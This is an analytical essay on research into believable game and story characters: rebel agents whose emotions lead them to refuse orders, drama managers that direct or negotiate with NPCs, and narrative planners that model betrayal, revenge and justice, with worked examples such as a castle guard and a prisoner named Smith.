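The 2014 proposal didn't specify how to calculate the intensity of a conflict, and the 2015 design uses emotion to do so. But emotion reflects how upset the agent is, which may have nothing to do with the order. In the third scenario, nothing is wrong with the destination, and the bot would have rebelled against any order that took it past the box and the cones. The scenario also ends with the rebellion, so it doesn't show what new goal the bot would form.

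The same problem would affect the companion whom the player orders to steal an amulet. Suppose thieves once robbed the companion in a similar shop, and the sight of this one brings back its distress, so it refuses. This refusal only resembles honesty, because the remembered case links the distress to the shop rather than to theft. The companion would be just as distressed if the player had ordered it to buy the amulet, and it might steal without hesitation from a stable that didn't resemble anything it remembered.

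The researchers mention a possible extension in which users could label scenes by their meaning, such as "a quarrel", so that the agent could match scenes with the same meaning even if they looked different. A companion that recognised "a theft" in this way would be much closer to an honest character, provided it could apply the label to its own plan before carrying it out.

### Whether sadness narrows attention

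The third scenario works only if a bad mood makes the bot focus on details, an idea the researchers took from psychology, where it had some support. *Attending to the big picture* (2002) reported two experiments. In one, people in sad moods were less likely than people in happier moods to classify geometric figures by their global features. In the other, they were less likely to use a general concept as a guide when reproducing a drawing from memory.

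A rival account already existed, and *A registered conceptual replication and extension of Gable and Harmon-Jones (2008)* (Goodhew, Denniston and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. In this account, attention depends on how strongly an emotion urges a person to approach or avoid something, whether or not the emotion is pleasant, so desire and disgust narrow attention, while contentment and sadness broaden it. The best-known evidence is a 2008 experiment by Gable and Harmon-Jones, which found that people's attention was narrower after pictures of desserts than after pictures of rocks. Coman and colleagues cite that experiment to show that strong motivation can also make people start with details. But if the account is right, a sad bot should be more likely to notice the whole driving course, and the third scenario would need a disgusted bot instead.

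Later studies have mostly failed to find either effect. De Luca, Verschoor and Hommel (2023), in *No Correlation Between Mood or Motivation and the Processing of Global*, repeated the dessert experiment and a related one in four online experiments with about 80 people each. Participants saw a picture and then looked for a target letter in a figure such as a large H made of small O's. They generally responded faster when the target was the large letter, and the type of picture did not reliably change this advantage. For response times, the data favoured a model with no such effect by factors of about 5 to 15. Goodhew and colleagues used a new set of pictures and also found no change in the breadth of attention, even after accounting for how pleasant and how tempting each participant found them.

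These results are only indirect evidence about the third scenario, because desserts don't make people sad. *Not feeling it* is closer to that scenario, because one of its two experiments used people's memories of their own lives to produce emotions. It reports no robust effect of emotion on the breadth of attention. In the other experiment, negative images broadened attention slightly, which is the opposite of what the scenario requires. In *The mystery remains*, Kolnes, Gentsch and colleagues (2022) likewise found that induced emotional states had no effect in two standard attention tasks.

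*Low Arousing Positive Affect Broadens Visual Attention and Alters the Thought-Action Repertoire* does report an effect of mood. People made an average of 3.3 global choices after a positive film, 1.7 after a neutral one and 1.4 after a negative one. The positive film made a significant difference, but the negative film did not differ significantly from the neutral one. This gives the 2015 design little support, because its bots perceive globally by default. A good mood doesn't change their perception, so only the effect of a negative mood matters.

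The textbook chapter *Positive Emotions* describes another hypothesis, that good moods strengthen whatever focus a person already has and bad moods reverse it. A bot that began with the whole scene would switch to details when it became sad, as in the third scenario. But a bot that was already searching the floor for a key would start noticing the room when sad.

Overall, the evidence does not support a dependable link between sadness and attention to detail. This matters less than it would for a theory of the mind, because the researchers wanted believable behaviour, not a complex model of cognition. An author could keep the rule as a dramatic convention, and an audience might well accept a grieving character who sees reminders everywhere. But the rule would then need evidence that audiences find it believable, since the psychology no longer provides much support.

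An agent's past can change what it perceives even without a model of sadness. *Same World, Differently Given* (Pae, 2026) presents an agent in a small grid world. The agent's slowly changing internal state feeds back into its perception, so it can encode the same observation differently depending on its history. The paper isn't about emotion or refusal, but a designer could use a similar mechanism without first deciding what sadness does to people.

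### Telling an agent how to feel

The agent also needs initial memories. To generate its own emotions, it would need a model of its personality, general rules about how people react to events, or both. Coman and colleagues proposed that users tell the agent how to feel, to avoid having to build these.

When the bot is facing a scene, the user enters a word such as "sad" in the chat window, and the bot stores a snapshot of the scene with that emotion. To apply the emotion to a single object, the user clicks on that object first. The researchers wanted this option because people often associate strong emotions with things that had little to do with the event, such as a cup that happened to be on the table during a bad argument. Different users would produce bots with different personalities, and one user could do the same by playing different roles.

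The bot in the third scenario may therefore never have had a bad experience with a box. It is sad about the box because somebody told it to be. Suppose a tester clicks on an orange box and enters "sad". Months later, a player orders the bot to cross the map, and it refuses to continue after passing an orange box and some orange cones. The tester's instruction has overridden the player's, although the tester never meant to forbid anything. To the player, the bot seems to have a will of its own.

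The bot can refuse to drive somewhere, but it is still compliant in that it cannot refuse an instruction to feel sad. The researchers also don't specify who may teach the bot, or which emotion should prevail if two users disagree.

The earlier paper *Emotional Memory and Adaptive Personalities* (Francis, Mehta and Ram, 2010) describes a memory that lets robot pets and virtual characters learn from experience by associating objects with their own emotional reactions. Francis and colleagues compare this to a person who runs away when a tiger roars and, the next time, runs as soon as they see the tiger. A separate model of the agent's personality monitors changes in these reactions to keep the agent's behaviour consistent. Players would find refusals based on such a memory easier to understand, especially if they had been there when the agent learned to be afraid. An author would also find these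 refusals harder to predict. Francis and colleagues note that game developers tend to avoid characters that adapt because they are difficult to test and debug.

Learned emotions wouldn't prevent accidental resemblances either, since an agent that really had hit an orange box could still object to orange cones. One remedy is to require a closer match before the agent recalls a memory. In the numerical example, a minimum similarity of 0.8 would rule out the collision, at 0.78, and the bot would carry on. But the pleasant drive, at 0.82 in a neutral mood, would only just pass, and a slightly different course might not remind the bot of anything. A strict minimum would therefore prevent some irrational refusals, but the character would seldom remember its past.

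The researchers also wanted the bot to print console messages reporting its mood and what it was paying attention to. From these, the player in June would at least learn that the cones were the problem, though not that a tester had caused it three months earlier.

It's also unclear how long such a motive should last. Gomes, Paiva and Martinho (2011) modelled two ways repeated recall can change how intense a memory is. In a downward spiral, a depressed individual feels a bad memory more strongly each time it returns. In habituation, the feeling weakens because the individual relives the memory in a setting that seems safe. If the bot worked this way, it might stop minding the box after enough uneventful trips, or it might come to refuse every route that passed a box. An author who wanted a stable motive would have to limit both effects.

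A player with access to the chat window could change the motive much faster. Nothing in the proposal would stop the player from typing "happy" in the box and ordering the bot to drive on.

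## When the plot needs an act the character has no reason for

An author's order differs from a player's because later events may depend on it. If a companion refuses to steal an amulet, the player can buy it or do without. But suppose an author has planned a story in which a guard opens the gate of a besieged castle at midnight. The besiegers come in, and the player, a guest of the duke, has to get the duke out alive. The author has also spent an hour of play showing that this guard is loyal to the duke. When the drama manager orders the guard to open the gate, the guard has no reason to obey, but the rest of the story can't happen if the gate stays shut.

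In *A Comparison of Interactive Narrative System Approaches Using Human Improvisational Actors*, Riedl explains why believability and a coherent plot can conflict. An audience judges whether an act is believable by what has recently happened, but in a coherent plot every event should bear on how the story ends, which nobody can judge from one scene. A guard that decides by what it sees and wants can be believable at every moment and still leave the story unable to progress.

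If the manager has full control (strong story), the guard opens the gate at midnight regardless of what the player has learned about the guard. With independent characters (strong autonomy), the guard opens it only if something in the castle provides a reason to. The story might still be good, or little might happen that night. Most methods for handling an unwilling character fall between these extremes.

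### Obeying in the most believable way

*Believable Agents and Intelligent Story Adaptation for Interactive Storytelling* (Riedl and Stern, 2006) describes a prototype for training military leaders that uses the Automated Story Director. The player is an army captain keeping order in a foreign marketplace. In the author's plot, a friendly merchant named Hassan fetches a bomb and plants it among the stalls, but it turns out to be a dud.

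The Director stores the plot as a plan whose steps are joined by causal links. A causal link records that one event makes a condition true and that a later event needs this condition. The castle story has two:

*guard opens gate* → (gate is open) → *besiegers enter* → (castle has fallen) → *player rescues duke*

The Director turns each step into an order, which names a condition to bring about and leaves the method to the character. The guard's order is to get the gate open, and the guard picks from the methods the author has written for opening gates, such as lifting the bar and walking away or letting in a wounded messenger. Some methods involve several characters. For example, a bystander may create a diversion so that Hassan can get his bomb without the player noticing. Similarly, another soldier could bring the guard a forged command from the duke.

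The guard also has to explain why it is interrupting its routine. For example, a shopkeeper who must leave to fetch a bomb says the shop is clean enough that the sweeping can wait. Similarly, the guard might say that the hinges need oil.

This works well if there is a messenger outside, because the guard can open the gate out of decency and remain loyal, but only if the author has written that method. If the only method is to lift the bar and walk away, the guard betrays the duke, because the design gives the guard no way to decline. Riedl and Stern expected their approach to increase players' sense of agency, but the paper reports no test with players.

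*Failing Believably*, a second paper from that year by Riedl and Stern, deals with characters whose own plans would damage the plot. Once the gate is open, a loyal guard would see the besiegers' torches and run to shut it, which would break the first causal link. The manager therefore also orders characters to avoid certain conditions. In the marketplace, Hassan's rival Saleh might pick up a weapon and walk towards him while Hassan must stay unharmed for the plot to continue. Saleh has to give up, and a player who saw the weapon will wonder why. The simplest solution is for Saleh to pretend that somebody has called him away, but it is better if Hassan pleads with him and Saleh relents.

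Before the story starts, a program labels each behaviour with the conditions it is bound to cause. While a character is under orders to avoid a condition, it can't begin any behaviour bound to cause that condition, so it looks for another method or another goal. If such a behaviour is already under way, the character enters a "restoration mode", in which it acts out a reason for stopping and undoes any damage. A guard who had already shut the gate would have to find a reason to open it again, such as a comrade's shout from outside.

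The characters in this design can't refuse the manager's goals, though they can fail at their own. They are in effect the opposite of a rebel agent, which abandons an order to protect its motives.

### Fitting the order among other goals

In *Directable Synthetic Characters* (2002), Assanie proposed that characters should work like improvising actors with an earpiece. A director who can see the whole world gives them instructions, and the characters find a natural way to carry them out.

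Assanie describes several ways an order can go wrong. It can be incompatible with another goal; for example, the gate can't be both open and shut. It can be out of character, given what the audience knows about the character's personality, role and mood. The switch from the old goal to the new one can also look abrupt, which is the problem the proposed program mainly deals with.

An ordinary agent picks the best goal for the moment and pursues it. Assanie's agent first collects several goals that would be reasonable, which Assanie calls an "improvisation set". It then estimates how smoothly each would lead into the order, using four kinds of evidence:

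- whether the character would probably have done it anyway
- how close the two goals are in the agent's hierarchy of goals
- whether they involve similar movements
- what the author has noted about each goal, such as how it relates to the character's emotions and personality

If pursuing one of these goals on the way to the order would work better than going straight to it, the agent does that first and then repeats the process.

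Suppose the guard is walking the wall when the order arrives. Its improvisation set might contain eating supper, questioning a stranger and checking the bar on the gate. The guard checks the bar first, because doing so brings it to the gate and puts its hands on the bar, and then lifts it. The player sees the guard move from its normal duties to treason without an awkward pause.

The author's notes could record that opening the gate is badly out of character. The agent would then have a reason to look for a better way to lead up to it, but it would still have to open the gate eventually. The method therefore suits orders that are merely inconvenient, such as leaving the wall to talk to the player.

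Assanie planned an evaluation but reported no results. One proposed test was to put people in the game and ask them to press a button whenever they thought a character was following direction. This would be a good way to compare an abrupt order with a smooth one. With the guard, the smooth version might only delay the button press until the bar came up.

### Negotiating over the act

In *Digital Storytelling for Competence Development in Games*, Santos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) let the character influence the decision in a system that trains people in project management and innovation. The system draws on Nicolas Szilas's argument that a drama manager and its characters should negotiate control, rather than one side being given it in advance.

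The manager has a library of cases, which are story fragments that an author considers interesting and useful for a particular lesson. In one case, Adam asks his colleague Bob to hand over an employee named Herb. Bob is very unhappy, but the manager favours having him agree because Herb might then do poor work for Adam out of loyalty to Bob, which would give the trainee a conflict to manage.

The negotiation begins when a character is about to act. The manager suggests several actions and scores each for narrative interest, based on how closely the situation resembles a stored case. The program that runs the characters then scores each action for credibility. The manager uses a set of thresholds to compare the two scores and select an action. If none is acceptable, the character does what it was already going to do.

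The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are invented for the guard.

| Suggested action | Narrative interest | Credibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open the gate to the besiegers | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Open the gate to a wounded messenger | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Fall asleep on duty | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Find a weak bar and report it | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If both thresholds are 0.5, only the messenger qualifies. If there is no messenger, nothing qualifies, and the guard keeps watch. But if the author lowers the credibility threshold to 0.1, treason qualifies too, and it has the highest narrative interest. The credibility threshold works much like a rebel agent's rebellion threshold and is just as easy to set badly. Santos and colleagues give no values for their thresholds and report no evaluation.

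The manager can also suggest a goal, which the character accepts or rejects according to its personal values. A guard that values loyalty could reject the goal of letting the besiegers in, which would effectively be a refusal. The system can allow this because it treats its story goals as optional. It builds on events that have already happened, waits for opportunities, and can abandon a goal without making the simulation fail. Abandoning a goal is reasonable in a training game, where another chance to practise handling conflict may arise, but it is harder to accept in the castle story, where every later scene depends on the gate being opened.

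In the Mitchell architecture, the character itself weighs the competing reasons. The architecture combines ideas from Stanislavski's theory of acting with defeasible logic, in which a stronger argument can defeat a weaker one. Here, the guard's duty to a wounded messenger might override its standing order to keep the gate shut.

### Giving the character a reason

An author can also change what the guard wants. Shirvani and Ware (2019), in *On Automatically Motivating Story Characters*, propose a model in which characters acquire new goals from their personalities, relationships and social norms. They designed it for a story planner in which characters act only to pursue their own goals.

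The author gives each character five scores between 0 and 1, for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each pair of characters has a relationship score between 0 and 1, where 0 means no relationship. Each action has a norm value of −1, 0 or 1, depending on how the characters' society regards it. A character *C*₁ then adopts a goal of another character *C*₂ with probability

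Agreeableness(*C*₁) × Extraversion(*C*₁) × Relationship(*C*₁, *C*₂)

Suppose the guard's brother is outside with the besiegers and wants to get into the castle. If the guard's agreeableness is 0.8, its extraversion 0.5 and its relationship with the brother 0.9, the probability is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. For a stranger, it is zero however agreeable the guard is. Relationships improve when one character helps another achieve a goal, so the author could prepare for midnight by having the brother save the guard's life in an earlier scene.

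The guard might also turn against the duke. When *C*₁ sees *C*₂ do something that society disapproves of, it may adopt the opposite of one of *C*₂'s goals as a punishment, with probability

Conscientiousness(*C*₁) × (1 − Relationship(*C*₁, *C*₂)) × (1 − Agreeableness(*C*₁)) × (1 − Openness(*C*₁))

Suppose the guard has a conscientiousness of 0.9 and an openness of 0.2, and sees the duke hang a prisoner without a trial. If its relationship with the duke is 0.8, the probability that it turns against him is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 3%. If the relationship has fallen to zero, the probability is about 14%. A less agreeable guard would be more likely to punish the duke, but also less likely to help its brother.

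The first formula oddly leaves out the duke. The guard has a 36% chance of adopting its brother's goal whether it loves the duke or despises him. Its loyalty can matter later, when it chooses a plan, because agreeable characters in the model prefer plans that cause less conflict with others. The guard could open the gate to the whole army or lower a rope for its brother. An agreeable guard would probably choose the rope, since this does the duke less harm. The guard would then have a convincing new goal but would leave the gate shut.

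An author who needs the gate open at midnight can't rely on a 36% chance that the guard will help either. The author could raise the guard's scores until it was certain to help, but a guard whose attachments change just before midnight, unseen by the player, is as obedient as one that takes direct orders. The method is more persuasive when the player sees the cause of the change, such as the brother's rescue or the hanging. Shirvani and Ware planned to test whether audiences find the resulting behaviour believable, but had not yet done so.

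### Refusing and changing the story

If the guard refuses and keeps the gate shut, the manager has to find another story. The Automated Story Director already has most of what this requires, because players break plots too. Before play begins, it works out how the player could break each causal link and prepares a new plan for each possibility. Riedl and Stern describe three kinds of repair, which it tries in order. They might apply to the guard's refusal as follows.

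1. **Restore the missing condition.** A cook whom the besiegers have bribed opens the gate instead.
2. **Remove the events that depended on it and fill the gap.** The besiegers never come through the gate. They tunnel under the wall, and the player still has to rescue the duke.
3. **Choose new goals and rebuild the plot.** The castle holds out, and the story becomes one about hunger and divided loyalties inside it.

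The marketplace prototype made similar repairs. If the player arrests Hassan before he has done anything wrong, the Director arranges his release. If the player finds the bomb on him, the Director can't release him, so an accomplice uses the arrest to stir up a riot. Riedl and Stern considered the riot more appealing than having the accomplice plant a second bomb. A repair can therefore produce a decent story, though they didn't claim it would be better than the original.

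*Dynamic Experience Management in Virtual Worlds for Entertainment, Education, and Training* (Riedl, Stern and colleagues, 2008) describes a tree of prepared plans with more than 2,000 complete storylines, even though the player can force only five changes per session. Most of these storylines differ in only one or two details. At each point, the player has an average of 2.87 ways to interfere with the current plan. If one character could also refuse one order at each point, the average would rise to 3.87. In an evenly branching tree, this would multiply the number of paths with five changes by (3.87 / 2.87)⁵, or about 4.5. The program generates the plans automatically, so the extra work would fall mainly on the computer, but somebody would still have to make sure the results are worth playing.

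The Director also favors the simplest repair, which often repeats what has just failed. When a player prevents one bombing, the Director tends to try another, and Riedl and colleagues report that users sometimes find this absurd, obsessive or frustrating. Refusals could make the problem worse, because if one loyal guard refuses an order and the manager gives it to a second loyal guard, that guard will refuse too. To avoid this, the manager would have to check the replacement's motives before changing the plot, and the Director's repairs include no such check.

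### The cost of refusing and the cost of obeying

Riedl and Stern allow only the player, not the characters, to force a repair, because they assume that the original plot is ideal and that every change makes it less effective. On this view, changing the story is worthwhile to preserve the player's freedom, but not that of a character such as a guard.

Mateas and Stern raise a more general objection in *Towards Integrating Plot and Character for Interactive Drama* (2000), written while they were designing what became *Façade*. They argue that a character in a story is there to take the actions that move the story forward, and that the right action depends on the state of the whole story. An autonomous character decides from its own goals, emotions and what it can perceive, so it lacks the information it needs to choose that action.

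Mateas and Stern also think that autonomy wastes the author's time. A manager has to guide characters often, even within a scene, and each new goal interacts with whatever the character is already doing, usually with unwelcome results. The author therefore has to make a character independent and then write ways to override that independence. Scenes with several characters are harder still. If a quarrel between two autonomous characters must reveal a secret, the author has to adjust their private goals until it happens to do so. Mateas and Stern preferred to write short joint plans that coordinate both characters directly.

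Some evidence suggests that characters take a long time to build. Riedl and colleagues converted the Director from the marketplace to *Little Red Riding Hood* in three weeks. A programmer described the new world's possible events in a couple of days, and building new characters took most of the remaining time. Those characters always followed orders, so characters with motives and believable refusals would presumably take longer.

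But forcing a character to obey can also harm the story. If the guard whom the player has come to trust lifts the bar for no reason, the besiegers arrive on time, but the player may stop believing in the guard and start looking for signs of the author's control in everything else. A refusal can also help the author before anyone plays the game, much as an actor's objection can in rehearsal. It shows the author that the plot depends on an act the character has no reason for, and the author can then add the brother or the messenger.

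Riedl tried to measure how much a forced act reduces believability, using human actors. Troupes improvised a murder mystery in which a detective, standing in for the player, questioned three suspects without knowing which was guilty. In six performances, the actors had no guidance. In three others, a director stopped the scene whenever five minutes passed without an important fact coming out, and whispered one to a suspect, who had to work it in.

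The detective identified the murderer in three of the six undirected performances and two of the three directed ones. Riedl takes this as strong support for the idea that direction helps bring about a chosen ending, but a difference this small could easily be chance. Practice may also have mattered, since each troupe that performed without direction did so twice, and the detective failed the first time and succeeded the second.

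Eleven people then watched a film of one performance, either free or directed, with the interruptions edited out. Their ratings showed no significant difference in character believability or story coherence. With so few viewers, the study could have missed a small or moderate difference. The orders were also fairly easy to follow, because a suspect in a murder case can find many reasons to mention a fact. Riedl makes no claim about arbitrary orders, and telling a loyal guard to commit treason is much closer to an arbitrary order.

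Riedl also describes an earlier live experiment by the Oz group, in which actors wearing headsets took orders from a human drama manager. They played a scene about a mugging in a bus terminal around a participant who didn't know the plan. Outside observers were acutely aware of inconsistencies in the characters' behaviour, but the participants reported none. This anecdotal evidence suggests that a player busy surviving a siege may overlook a forced act that would be obvious to an observer.

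The damage probably also depends on how well the player knows the character. If the player first meets the guard at five to midnight, they haven't seen an hour of loyalty that the treason would contradict. An author who wants both a fixed plot and characters who can refuse could therefore give the essential orders to characters the player hardly knows.

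## Betrayal, revenge and justice as changes of intention

The guard in the castle causes trouble because the author decided what the guard would do before asking why. *Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2010) describes a planner that must find a reason for every act while it constructs the plot. Amos-Binks and colleagues (2019) built on that planner to model a character who turns against another. Their character, a prisoner named Smith, cooperates with a warden until the warden blocks Smith's only way to clear his name. Smith then takes revenge or reports the warden to the authorities.

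### Plans in which every act has a reason

An ordinary planner looks only for a sequence of events that leads to the ending the author wants. In Riedl and Young's example, the author wants a princess locked in a tower and a king dead, so the planner has the princess kill the king and then lock herself in the tower. Each step is possible and the ending is correct, but a reader would have no idea why she did either, because the planner treats the author's goals as if the characters shared them.

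Riedl and Young's planner checks causal links and characters' intentions separately. Like an ordinary planner, it makes sure each step has the conditions it needs. It also requires every step a character takes to serve one of that character's own goals. Only accidents, involuntary reactions and forces of nature are exempt.

The planner groups each goal with the steps that serve it. Riedl and Young call this group a frame of commitment, and Amos-Binks and colleagues call it an intention frame, which they write as

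*I* = ⟨AGENT, *g*, *m*, *σ*, *T*⟩

Here AGENT is the character, *g* is its goal, *T* is the set of steps it takes towards *g* (its subplan), and *σ* is the step that achieves *g*. The motivating step *m* comes before the others and explains why the character has the goal. Riedl and Young define *m* as an event that makes it reasonable for the character to want *g*. Amos-Binks and colleagues define it as an event that makes *g* false, which presumably gives the character a reason to make it true again.

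The planner works backwards from the ending, so it often picks a character's act before finding a motive for it. In the castle story, it would start from the open gate and have the guard open it. It would then tentatively assign the guard a goal that this act could serve, such as letting his brother in, and look for an earlier event that could give him that goal, such as a plea from the brother. If the author has supplied no suitable event, the planner abandons this plan and tries another, so the guard would never have to commit treason without a motive.

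The reason can be very slight, however. Riedl and Young's main example is a loose version of *Aladdin* that must end with King Jafar married to Jasmine and a genie dead. Jafar orders Aladdin to fetch a magic lamp, and the order alone gives Aladdin that goal because he is "loyal to the death". Later, Aladdin kills the genie because it looks frightening. Both acts pass the planner's test, but Aladdin has no values to check an order against, so he is still a compliant agent, although the audience now knows why he complies.

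Language models also often failed at this kind of planning in 2025. In *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?*, Wang and Kreminski (2025) gave six models the *Aladdin* problem 30 times each. Four never solved it, while OpenAI's o1 solved it 14 times and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 solved it 15 times. Both solved a spy story in all 30 attempts when it only had to be causally sound. Most of o1's failed *Aladdin* plans were causally sound too, but characters acted without a valid intention, often from motives that the story hadn't established. Much stronger models have appeared since.

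### A test with readers

Riedl and Young tested their planner on 32 students from a game design course. Some read an *Aladdin* story by an ordinary planner, in which Aladdin kills a dragon, takes its lamp and hands it to Jafar for no stated reason. The others read the new planner's story, which had all the same events plus the ones that motivated them.

The researchers measured comprehension with QUEST, a psychological model of how people answer questions about stories. QUEST represents a reader's understanding as a graph of events, states and goals, with links that record, for example, that an event gave rise to a goal or that one goal serves another. The model predicts that people will find an answer good if certain kinds of link lead to it from the point in the graph that the question is about.

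The students rated question-and-answer pairs from 1 (very bad answer) to 4 (very good answer). In one pair, the question was why Aladdin slew the dragon, and the answer was that Jafar had ordered him to get the lamp. If a story conveys its characters' goals clearly, readers should give high ratings to the answers that QUEST predicts are good and low ratings to the rest.

| Story | Mean rating of "good" answers | Mean rating of "poor" answers |
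| --- | --- | --- |
| Intentional planner | 3.20 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary planner | 2.99 | 1.30 |

Both differences were in the expected direction. The difference for poor answers was statistically significant, and the one for good answers just missed the usual threshold (*p* < 0.0585). Riedl and Young call this strong evidence that their planner helps readers understand characters' goals.

I think this is modest evidence, since the differences are small and come from a single pair of stories. The intentional story was also longer and stated some goals outright, such as "King Jafar wants to marry Jasmine", so its readers could find some answers in the text. Riedl and Young doubted that either point mattered but did not control for them. They also noticed that readers of the ordinary story tended to accept an explanation if nothing in the story ruled it out, so an author may be able to leave some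 acts unexplained.

### When a character may give up a goal

Characters in Riedl and Young's planner can't fail. If two of them want incompatible things, the planner lets each succeed in turn, so no character is ever thwarted and left with a grievance.

In the short 2018 paper *Plan-Based Intention Revision*, Amos-Binks and Young proposed rules for when a character should give up a goal. They wanted to avoid a "fairweather" character, who drops a goal at the first complication. Their rules draw on the work of Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who held that a committed agent drops a goal only after achieving it or coming to believe it is unachievable.

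A character reconsiders its goal when an event threatens a causal link in its subplan, but drops the goal only if it can find no other subplan. For example, a companion sent to buy an amulet finds the shop locked. It waits if it believes the shop will open in the morning, but adopts another goal if it believes the shopkeeper has left town for good with the amulet. The character bases its search for a new subplan on its beliefs, which can be false.

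Amos-Binks and Young call a change of intention an intention revision and write it as a pair ⟨*I*ᴿ, *I*′⟩. The same character holds both intentions. The goal of the old intention, *I*ᴿ, is unachievable, and the new intention, *I*′, has a different goal.

### The Prison story

In the example by Amos-Binks and colleagues, the player is the warden and Smith is an NPC. The original plan has six steps:

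1. Smith makes friends with the warden.
2. They agree on a shared plan to clear Smith's name.
3. Smith embezzles money in a scheme of the warden's.
4. Smith requests a trial.
5. The warden approves the request.
6. Smith testifies, which clears his name.

At the fifth step, the player denies the trial instead. This breaks the causal link

*warden approves trial* → (Smith has a trial) → *Smith testifies*

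Smith reconsiders his goal of clearing his name and drops it because he finds no other way to achieve it. He also concludes that the warden has betrayed him, because the two had a shared plan. The warden has given up on helping Smith and now wants to retire rich.

Smith then adopts one of two new goals. If he chooses revenge, he secretly makes errors in the accounts and ruins the scheme. If he chooses justice, he notifies the IRS, the US tax authority, which investigates the warden and secures a conviction. Amos-Binks and colleagues give no rule for choosing between the two. A rule could be based on his motives, since an honest Smith would presumably go to the IRS.

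The story still works with either revenge or justice as the new goal, because the author requires only that Smith end up content, and both goals satisfy that requirement. If the author had required Smith to walk free, neither would have been enough.

Smith also has to be out of options before he can turn on the warden. If he believed he could appeal to a judge, he would keep trying to clear his name, however betrayed he felt. This is sensible, but many wronged characters in fiction would both appeal and seek revenge.

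### The definitions and an error in one of them

The definitions of revenge and justice depend on what Amos-Binks and colleagues call an exceptional action, an action by the player, such as denying the trial, that threatens a causal link in the current plan.

**Betrayal.** A betrayed intention is a pair ⟨*I*ₐ, *I*ᵦ⟩. In the Prison story, *I*ₐ is the warden's intention to retire rich and *I*ᵦ is Smith's intention to clear his name. The printed definition has three conditions:

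- *T*(*I*ₐ) has an effect that threatens a causal link in *T*(*I*ᵦ)
- sharedPlan(*g*), where *g* is the goal of *I*ᵦ
- AGENT(*I*ₐ) = AGENT(*I*ᵦ)

The last condition must be a mistake. It makes the betrayer and the betrayed the same character, so the warden's denial would not count as a betrayal of Smith. The condition should be AGENT(*I*ₐ) ≠ AGENT(*I*ᵦ). The equals sign may have been copied from the preceding definition, of intention revision, where it is correct because one character replaces its own goal.

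Even with this correction, the definition is too broad. The term sharedPlan(*g*) records that somebody shares a plan for the goal, but not who shares it. If a judge who had never met Smith blocked the trial for reasons of his own, he would count as having betrayed Smith. Adding the two partners' names to the term, as in sharedPlan(*g*, Smith, warden), would solve this.

**Revenge.** A revengeful intention is also a pair ⟨*I*ₐ, *I*ᵦ⟩, but *I*ₐ now belongs to Smith and *I*ᵦ to the warden. It has two conditions:

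- *T*(*I*ₐ) has an effect that threatens a causal link in *T*(*I*ᵦ)
- AGENT(*I*ᵦ) earlier took an exceptional action that made AGENT(*I*ₐ) reconsider an intention

This doesn't require a betrayal, which seems right, because people also take revenge on enemies who never promised them anything. But it also doesn't require Smith to intend any harm. He would meet both conditions if he ruined the warden through an arithmetic mistake while pursuing some other goal.

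**Justice.** A just intention is a single intention *I* with the goal servedJustice(AGENT₂), where AGENT₂ earlier took an exceptional action that made AGENT(*I*) reconsider. Amos-Binks and colleagues explain that revenge subverts a value system while justice adheres to it. The formula doesn't include the value system, so the story's author must decide which events count as serving justice. The categories can overlap. The conviction prevents the warden from retiring rich, so if it counts as part of Smith's subplan, his just intention also counts as revenge.

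Since only the player can take an exceptional action, NPCs can seek revenge or justice only against the player. The guard could not take revenge on the duke, for instance, unless the player controlled the duke. An author who wanted feuds between NPCs would have to extend the definition to actions by any character.

### A blocked goal and a hidden revenge

The rebel agent of 2014 rebels because an order, plan or situation conflicts with its motives, while Smith rebels because he can no longer get what he wants. He embezzles without objecting, and Smith would never have caused any trouble if the warden had approved the trial. A companion motivated by honesty would have objected at the third step, while the shared plan was still going well.

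This makes Smith's rebellion easier to compute, because a program can check whether a subplan still exists by searching for one. But it also means a player could keep Smith obedient indefinitely, whatever they asked him to do, as long as they never blocked his goal.

Smith also hides his revenge from its target. When a companion refuses to steal, the player knows and can argue, offer money or find another thief. Smith appears to keep cooperating while he falsifies the accounts, so the player may find out only when the scheme collapses. Secrecy helps the revenge succeed, because a warden who noticed the errors could have them corrected. The definition doesn't require secrecy, though, and Smith would also satisfy it by burning the ledgers in front of the warden.

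Amos-Binks and colleagues place these behaviours in Aha and Coman's 2017 framework for rebellion. They classify all three as "explicit", because the rebellion has observable effects even though no character announces it beforehand, and as "inward-oriented", meaning that the rebel changes its own behaviour instead of preventing somebody else's. The second label fits a refusal better than revenge, since Smith falsifies the accounts to stop the warden from retiring rich.

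The framework treats one party as the rebel and the other as the one rebelled against. In the Prison story, the warden rebels first by abandoning the shared plan, and Smith then rebels against the warden. Amos-Binks and colleagues call this a chain of rebellion and suggest extending the framework to cover it. They acknowledge that revenge may fall outside the framework, which was meant for constructive rebellion.

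### The test that remained a proposal

To find out whether readers would understand these changes of heart, Amos-Binks and colleagues proposed another QUEST test. They wrote twelve question-and-answer pairs about the Prison story, six for betrayal and three each for revenge and justice. These are some of them:

| Question | Answer | Predicted rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did the warden deny Smith's trial? | Because the warden wanted to retire rich | Good |
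| Why did the warden deny Smith's trial? | Because he had a shared plan with Smith | Bad |
| Why did Smith want revenge? | Because Smith was betrayed | Good |
| Why did Smith want revenge? | Because he wanted to be exonerated | Bad |

Readers' ratings of the bad answers show whether they see the new goal as separate from the old one. If readers thought Smith wanted revenge in order to clear his name, they would rate the last answer highly, and the model of their understanding would be wrong.

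But they might rate it highly for another reason. Smith wants revenge partly because he wanted to clear his name and the warden stopped him, so the answer is incomplete but not absurd. Asking readers why Smith wanted revenge also tells them that he did, so the test can't show whether they would have recognised the accounting errors as revenge by themselves. An open question, such as why Smith made the errors, would be more informative.

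The researchers left both the implementation and the test to future work, and no later test of the three behaviours seems to exist. *Publications*, the list from Young's research group, Liquid Narrative, includes a 2018 paper on the subjective experience of intention revision but no study of betrayal, revenge or justice from 2019 to 2023. This is only weak evidence that no such test exists, because the list also omits the 2019 paper, which came from outside the group.

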